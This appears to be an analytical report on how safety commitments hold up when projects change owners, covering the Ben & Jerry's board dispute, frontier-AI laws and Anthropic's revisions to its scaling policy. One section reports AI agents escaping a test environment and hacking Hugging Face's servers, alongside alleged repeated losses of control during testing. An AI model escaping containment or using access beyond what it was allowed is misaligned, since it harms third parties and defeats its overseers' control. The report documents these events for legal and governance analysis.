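### Ben & Jerry's and the board Unilever could not remove

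Courts have barely begun to interpret the contracts that protect safety commitments at AI companies, but a contract at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's offers a comparison. It has given the company an independent board since 2000, under two owners, and the dispute over it has led to two federal lawsuits. It includes many of the terms that a careful parent company would want when spinning off an AI project: overseers who choose their own successors, a veto over products, yearly funding, and obligations that bind the next owner.

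The agreement with Unilever, which Law Insider reproduces, created a board of eleven, including seven independent directors who would nominate their successors each year. Conopco, Unilever's US subsidiary, could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards or approving marketing if a majority reasonably found the action inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Conopco kept control of finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

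Ben & Jerry's also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, an amount that would rise with prices and the volume of ice cream sold. If both doubled, it would owe $4.4 million. But the board could send a share to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation only if none of the foundation's trustees disparaged the company. After ten years, the payments could end if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever."

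Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, described the board as permanent, saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The former directors cite him in their brief, published as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

The weakness was in section 9.07, near the end of the contract, which lists the people who may enforce it without having signed it:

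- Individual directors may sue over the removal or appointment of directors.
- Two named people, acting jointly, may enforce terms that include protections for jobs, wages and the company's presence in Vermont. Conopco must pay their reasonable legal costs.
- The foundation may enforce a one-time gift of at least $5 million.

The list does not include the board's powers over the social mission and the brand, or the yearly charitable payments. Only the parties could enforce those terms, and after the merger the parties were Conopco and its subsidiary, Ben & Jerry's.

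Ben & Jerry's board decided in 2021 to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year, Unilever arranged to sell the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger. Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale (Fortune (2022)). A judge refused to block it while the case continued because he saw no irreparable harm, even though the two sides had agreed in the contract that any breach would cause such harm. They settled that December, and this time the independent directors signed as parties. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make several payments, including $2 million a year for ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

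The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of stopping Ben & Jerry's four times from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and of threatening to dismantle the board (Fortune (2024)). They later added a claim that Unilever had forced out the chief executive for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

On December 6, 2025, Unilever separated its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company called Magnum. According to the directors' brief, Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. Within ten days it adopted a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, and a new code of conduct that directors had to sign. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever (Bloomberg Law, *Ben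 & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026).

### The claims that survived

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The directors had argued that this reading of the contract made Unilever's promises worthless, because the decision to sue Unilever would fall to Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed. Castel accepted that the board's powers and the limits on its right to sue were "in tension," but he held that the contract's list of those powers was complete and did not include suing for the company (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

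The surviving claims are those backed by written enforcement rights. Former directors can challenge the new eligibility rules, since section 9.07 lets them sue over removals. They can also sue in their own names over payments that Unilever allegedly missed under the 2022 settlement, which they had signed (Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). The broader censorship claims and the claim about the foundation's yearly funding did not survive.

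The rest of the case might have survived if section 9.07 had included one more sentence allowing any independent director to enforce the board's powers. OpenAI's safety committee is in a stronger position on this point because its approval right comes from a contract with the nonprofit, which the company does not own.

Castel also replaced Unilever with Magnum as the main defendant. So the duties passed to the next owner, as the agreement's clause on successors was meant to ensure. But a new owner bound by a contract can still interpret it differently. Magnum says its changes follow "the spirit and letter of the merger agreement," and that Castel ruled only that the remaining claims may proceed, not that they are right (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*).

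Magnum has a case for term limits, which are common on boards, because the agreement let the independent directors keep one another in office indefinitely. Magnum also accuses the former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and says they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, Magnum would have had less reason to rewrite the rules itself if the agreement had let a neutral person remove a director for misconduct.

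Ten days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Under the 2000 agreement, the sitting independent directors would have chosen them. The company has an independent board again, but it is unknown whether the board can act against Magnum's wishes.

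The term "social mission" was vague enough that both sides could claim to be defending it. The company's mission statement calls it both "progressive" and "nonpartisan," so the directors could cite decades of activism, while Unilever and Magnum argued that the brand had to stay out of party politics (BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026)).

### Which terms held, and who paid

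| Case | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who would learn of a breach | Remedy | Next owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad's CRISPR bans | The patent owners and the licensee, together | The patent owners | The patent owners, if they check | Loss of the licence, or a patent suit | Bound if it needs the patents |
| AstraZeneca's price promise | AstraZeneca, for its public pledge; both parties, for the licence | Oxford, for whatever the licence contains | AstraZeneca, which knew its own costs | Mostly bad publicity | Sublicensees owe what their own contracts require |
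| 2U's undertakings on edX | 2U and the nonprofit, together | The nonprofit | Learners, for free courses; 2U, for data use | Not public | Uncertain after a bankruptcy, and for five years at most |
| 23andMe's sale conditions | The buyer, with the court or the states | The court and the states | The attorneys general, from yearly reports | Court orders | Bound as a condition of the sale; a later buyer might need new terms |
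| Ben & Jerry's board | The parties, plus anyone with an enforcement right over the clause | Directors, for appointments and removals; otherwise only the parties | The directors, while they have seats | Damages or a court order | Magnum took over the duties |

The Broad's bans have no known breaches, but they have not been seriously tested. AstraZeneca kept to its price for as long as it considered the pandemic to be under way. The edX undertakings seem to have survived the bankruptcy but have since expired. 23andMe's terms are less than two years old. The Ben & Jerry's board lasted a quarter of a century under its first owner, then lost most of its members within seven weeks of a second owner taking over.

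Enforcement usually cost the weaker side more than it could easily afford. For 23andMe, taxpayers paid the states' lawyers, and the ombudsman's fees came out of money that would otherwise have gone to creditors. Volunteers and charities pursued Oxford's licence. The Ben & Jerry's foundation joined the lawsuit after its funding stopped (McQuiston (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*), and by July 2026 it was warning that its operations were at risk. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

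Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen told Fortune (2026) that it is hard to fight a much bigger company with "all the money in the world for lawyers," so he has turned to public opinion and threatened a boycott. That may work against an ice cream company, because shoppers can stop buying its products, but it would do little against a company that sells protein models to forty drug makers.

The 2000 agreement included a promise to pay legal costs, but only for the two named people and the terms they could enforce. Independent directors who sued over their removal were not covered. A promise of repayment also helps only someone who can afford to pay lawyers until the case ends, which takes years in a dispute like this one. Tarn Bio could instead put $1 million into an account held by a neutral third party when it signs the licence, and let the laboratory draw on it as soon as an independent lawyer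 confirms that the laboratory's claim is reasonable.

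## Laws that apply whoever owns the project

A safety law binds anyone who does the work it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public official can enforce it at public expense. The new laws on advanced AI work this way, but most of their duties apply only to large developers. A project that leaves a large group can therefore lose most of those duties immediately.

### Three state laws and the EU AI Act

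California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. One such risk is that a model gives expert help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must send California's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

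SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to outside testing, but it doesn't require an outside test. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and nearly the same framework rules. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

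The EU AI Act sets its threshold for stricter duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to DLA Piper (2025). A company that puts a general-purpose model above this threshold on the EU market must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

| Law | Starts | Thresholds for the strictest duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
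|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | 72 hours | Attorney general, with the state's emergency management agency | Same as New York |
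| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models; fines from August 2, 2026 | 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue | Without undue delay | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's fines, which The Next Web described when they came into force, could badly hurt a small company. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined nine months' revenue.

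### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 makes a large developer's internal policy legally binding for as long as the policy is in effect. Adam Billen, who spoke in favor of the bill at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, said it would be the first law to hold companies to safety promises they had already made. A dispute about OpenAI shows how that might work.

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI said it would rate each new model from tier one to tier three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

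OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, with their results. OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers but didn't publish them. That might answer the charge of ignoring its framework, but not the separate requirement to publish.

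OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted the four missing assessments for each release separately. Either amount would be trivial for a company valued at $852 billion. Only the attorney general can ask a court for the fine, so the Midas Project could publish its complaint but not sue under SB 53.

### A spin-out with $20 million in revenue

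Suppose a technology group with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. All three states would treat the group as a large frontier developer. On July 1, 2028, the project becomes a separate company, which takes the model with it and earns $20 million a year.

All three laws count the revenue of a company's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. If the group keeps 60% of the votes, the combined revenue is still about $2 billion and the new company is large. If the group keeps 20% and has no other control, the new company probably counts only its own $20 million. But the laws don't define control, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors.

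The timing is also unclear because the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a court counts the affiliates a company had during that year, a former subsidiary could still qualify as large through the end of 2029, since it belonged to the group for half of 2028. If a court counts only current affiliates, the strictest duties end on the day the subsidiary separates.

California's and New York's laws cover a person who "has trained" a frontier model. A subsidiary that trained such a model is still the same legal person after its parent group sells it, so it remains a frontier developer. A newly formed company that receives the model from the group hasn't trained anything, so the two laws, read literally, don't cover it, even though it has the same model.

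That might change once the new company trains the model further. All three laws count later fine-tuning toward a model's training total. If the new company uses another 0.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the total rises to 1.6 × 10²⁶, well above the threshold. But the California and New York laws also depend on how much computing power the developer itself "has used, or intends to use," and the new company has used very little. It is unclear from the texts whether the group's training counts as the new company's. The Illinois law covers a person who "trains" a frontier model, in the present tense, so even a subsidiary that finished its training before it left might argue that the law doesn't cover it.

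If the new company is a frontier developer but not a large one, California still requires it to report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model, protect whistleblowers, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It no longer needs a safety framework or published risk assessments. Illinois also exempts it from the audit. All three states reserve their main fines for large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking the $1 million penalty.

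New York and Illinois make a transfer harder to hide. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a new disclosure statement whenever a frontier model changes owner, and Illinois has the same rule. A private developer's statement must also list anyone who owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. A large private spin-out would therefore have to name a former parent that held such a stake. The company with $20 million in revenue would not have to file a statement.

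Becoming a separate company can also add legal duties. New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. A project that leaves such a university to become a company loses that exemption, so the act applies if the company trains a frontier model.

California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier." That is reasonable for a start-up with a modest model, but a spin-out that takes a large group's best model with it isn't behind the frontier. A start-up with a lot of capital and few customers may not be either. Discovery Loop, with its $1.2 billion seed round, could probably pay for a very large training run long before it earned $500 million in a year.

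New York's original law could have covered such a company sooner because it based its thresholds on the cost of computing. Lawmakers agreed to replace those thresholds with the revenue test (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). California may revisit its definitions, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

A parent could contractually require the new company to meet every duty of a large frontier developer under SB 53, even if its revenue doesn't exceed $500 million, for as long as it holds the model or anything derived from it. The new company would leave with most of the necessary documents already written. A parent that is itself a large developer should find this requirement easy to defend, because it has to follow the same rules.

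None of these laws would help with Tarn Bio's outside tests. They cover models that can do a wide range of tasks, and a model that designs proteins probably doesn't qualify, however dangerous its designs might be.

### When a public statement is deceptive

Consumer law applies regardless of how much computing power a company uses, and it generally covers small companies as well as large ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. The FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI in 2023 over possible unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the much smaller Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. Neither step was a finding that a company had broken the law.

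Suppose Tarn Bio's website tells drug makers that an independent laboratory tests every model before release, but the laboratory had three days with an earlier version. California could argue that the statement misled customers, who would assume that someone had tested the version they were buying. It wouldn't matter whether Tarn Bio had promised testing in a contract or its charter.

California's unfair-competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of Tarn Bio's forty customers as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $100,000. The maximum for a company that had misled 10,000 customers would be $25 million.

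This protection ends if the company withdraws the statement. Tarn Bio could delete the sentence from its website, tell its customers, and stop testing. It is also responsible only for its own statements, so an old page on the Tarn Institute's site wouldn't count unless Tarn Bio repeated or relied on it. Vague statements are hard to prove false, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to replace "eight weeks of testing by a university laboratory" with "a strong commitment to safety." A parent can prevent that by requiring the new company to publish an exact description of its tests and keep it up to date.

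### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

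The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards from its experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

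The state relies on two laws, one of which is the unfair-competition law. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and failed to follow its internal policies.

The escape alone doesn't prove deception, since a company can honestly believe that its test environment is secure and be wrong. The earlier warning signs matter because OpenAI's assurances would be much harder to defend if it repeated them after its staff had seen agents get out.

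The other claim is *public nuisance*, which covers conditions that harm or interfere with a considerable number of people. California has used this law against companies that sold lead paint. The claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so a developer can't avoid it by making no promises. But Bonta has to persuade a court that unsafe testing in one company's research environment threatens the public at large. The complaint argues that any product or service with an internet connection could be at risk.

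Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from practices he calls risky. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. Other laboratories' difficulties may help OpenAI show that its precautions were reasonable, but they aren't evidence that its statements were accurate.

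At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT caused to children and adults. The Florida Attorney General's Office also combines deceptive-practices and nuisance claims, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A founder who moves to a new company can still face that kind of personal claim.

### Why California may have avoided the MOU

Bonta already had the 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit, but the first page of the complaint cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The reasons for that choice can only be inferred.

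The MOU mostly concerns who makes safety decisions and what they may consider. It sets no standard for a secure test environment. To prove a breach, the state might need board minutes showing that directors had put sales ahead of safety, or evidence that managers had bypassed the safety committee. Such evidence would be hard to get without OpenAI's cooperation, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

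The state can seek fines under the unfair-competition law but not under the MOU, and it can seek them from both the company and the nonprofit. A win under that law would also be more useful against other AI developers than a win under the MOU, since none of them has an MOU with California.

SB 53's reporting rules may not have clearly covered the attack either. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The developer must also report harm on a catastrophic scale, and any case where a model deceives it to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that a two-and-a-half-day attack on another company met none of these conditions.

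California's unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state can sometimes use it to enforce a different law. SB 53's own fines apply only to large developers, but if a court allowed the state to enforce SB 53 this way, the attorney general could seek penalties from a small spin-out that failed to report a serious incident.

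## Safety policies the new company can rewrite

SB 53 can hold a large developer to its safety framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework. AI companies keep most of their detailed safety commitments in these policies, including what they test for, how they guard a model and when they would stop. The best documented is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic lists every version since 2023 on its website, so anyone can check what changed.

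Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the employee who oversees the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The trust can advise against a change but has no veto. Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53 in a separate document, so the policy remains voluntary.

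*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary laboratory commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. This is one researcher's judgment, but the RSP's amendment rule supports it.

### Small changes from 2023 to 2025

The first RSP, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

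When Anthropic published the second version of its safety policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new version extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic (2026) says avoids rushed, lower-quality testing. That explanation is plausible and a three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic could double a deadline it had missed without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

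In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

That May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting models from sophisticated insiders or from any insiders compromised by a state. It argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. It made this change the same month it began applying ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting the standard.

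### The promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels." The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include the most demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop well-funded attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Many of the company's own plans went into a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments."

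Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In February, "highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
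- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to hurry.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the US government had shown little interest in AI safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

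The policy also argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected this problem, though it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen."

Critics reject the reasoning behind this. In a later essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Replying in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. On this view, a company that stops first could make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing itself, while its own safety standards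 remain "woefully inadequate."

Anthropic's argument is stronger against a pause of several years than against one of three months. Even if Anthropic is right about long pauses, it could have kept the promise and added an exception for them.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, without promising to do so. The same month it let the trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show the completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

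The July version also clarified the threshold for "highly capable" models. If AI research would have slowed to half its former speed, but AI tools doubled it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress had not sped up. Both promises to delay depend on this threshold, so changing its definition can matter as much as changing the promises.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

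In the same week that it gave up the promise to pause, Anthropic kept its bans on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

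The contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but the label put more at risk. Anthropic could keep the two limits whatever its rivals did, if it was willing to lose the customer. If it had paused for long, it might have lost its place among the leading developers.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision on pausing. According to The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark.

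In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published November 30, Amodei (2026) addresses the same charge, whether or not he had the statement in mind. He argues that responsible practices at a leading company spread to its competitors, a process he calls a "Race to the Top." He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. But he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

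Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and has paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

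The delay probably costs Anthropic money. Its revenue averaged about $850 million a week in the first nine months of the year. If the next model would have raised that by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost the company about $510 million.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial." Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. But slower progress was only one possible benefit. If 100 people stay on safety work for a year, their 100 person-years of labor could easily matter more than the six-week delay.

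Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of its research, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

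### The argument from capital

Some critics think that no company in Anthropic's position can keep an expensive safety commitment for long. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI research needs outside money.
2. Investors want returns.
3. Safety sometimes lowers returns.
4. The people who control the company will then give way.

Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion in the AI Now Institute's report, writing that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" despite their different legal structures.

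The first premise is close to true for companies that train the largest models. OpenAI began on donations and needed investors within four years. By 2026 Anthropic's operating loss was less than 4% of revenue, so its customers were paying for most of its work, but it had also committed to enormous spending on computing power. A small spin-out may be able to cover its costs with fees. The need for money also varies over time. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after its stock market debut, when it had more cash than ever.

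Investors generally want returns, though OpenAI's early investors agreed to a cap on their profits. Those who invested in 2024, however, insisted that the company restructure.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" mainly challenges the third premise. In September he described Anthropic's aim as showing that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Other evidence suggests that safety can be affordable. Anthropic says that it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP.

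This works best for practices that job applicants and customers can see. An applicant can read a safety policy but will rarely know whether outside testers had a model for two days or eight weeks. Mowshowitz also worries that some applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. In any case, the premise is only that safety sometimes lowers returns, and the Pentagon dispute shows that it does.

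The fourth premise is the weakest. Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed a model, and its founders hold enough votes that shareholders could not have stopped them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, then had to take him back because the staff could leave, not simply because investors wanted him back.

A critic could reply, perhaps with some truth, that a well-publicized refusal is good marketing because Anthropic sells trust. But if every costly decision counts as marketing, nothing a company does could be evidence against the argument. A costly precaution that customers and applicants never hear about would be a better test, but outsiders are least able to observe those.

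Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company listed first and slowed down afterward. That order is consistent with Karpf's suspicion, but also with the company wanting enough money to afford a delay.

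The February rewrite is the clearest case of erosion at Anthropic, but investor pressure may not explain it. Anthropic blamed its rivals and the lack of regulation, though it would have had little reason to mention pressure from investors if there was any. Even so, a laboratory funded entirely by donations might make the same decision if it thought a careless competitor was about to overtake it. Founders therefore need to know which pressure they are guarding against, because shares with extra votes can protect a policy from shareholders but not from competitive pressure.

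A safety commitment that depends only on the leaders' resolve will probably erode, though this is not inevitable. If they resist pressure to weaken it nine times out of ten, the chance that they resist ten times in a row is about 35%.

### Making a quiet revision harder

**Notice periods.** Anthropic can publish a new RSP on the day it takes effect, as it did in February. By contrast, it gave customers five weeks' notice of new usage rules, which it published on October 8 and which took effect on November 12, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). If the RSP had required 60 days' notice, the promise to pause would have stayed in force until April 25, and staff, trustees and outside researchers could have argued for an exception instead of a full rewrite. Anthropic revised two unclear passages in version 3.0 within six weeks after readers pointed them out, so comments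 can make a difference.

The trust could have vetoed the February rewrite if the amendment rule had required its approval instead of consultation. The veto would have mattered because the directors the trust had chosen did not become a majority of the board until April. The trustees might have found Anthropic's reasons convincing and approved the change anyway, but the company would have had to convince people with no shares in it. Anthropic already needs the trust's approval for a risk report if it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers create. It could apply the same rule to changes in the policy.

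Anthropic does better than most companies at publishing comparisons between old and new versions of its safety commitments. Its website has marked-up copies showing the changes in several smaller revisions, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy since the previous report. When the company completes or substantially changes a roadmap goal, it keeps the old wording and target date online (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

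Anthropic's list of RSP versions does not link to a marked-up copy of version 3.0, the biggest change. Because version 3.0 is a complete rewrite, a marked-up copy would be mostly crossed-out text. A table listing each old promise and whether Anthropic had kept, changed or dropped it would be more useful. Anthropic explained the February change openly, but a table would have saved readers from comparing two long documents to find out what else it had dropped.

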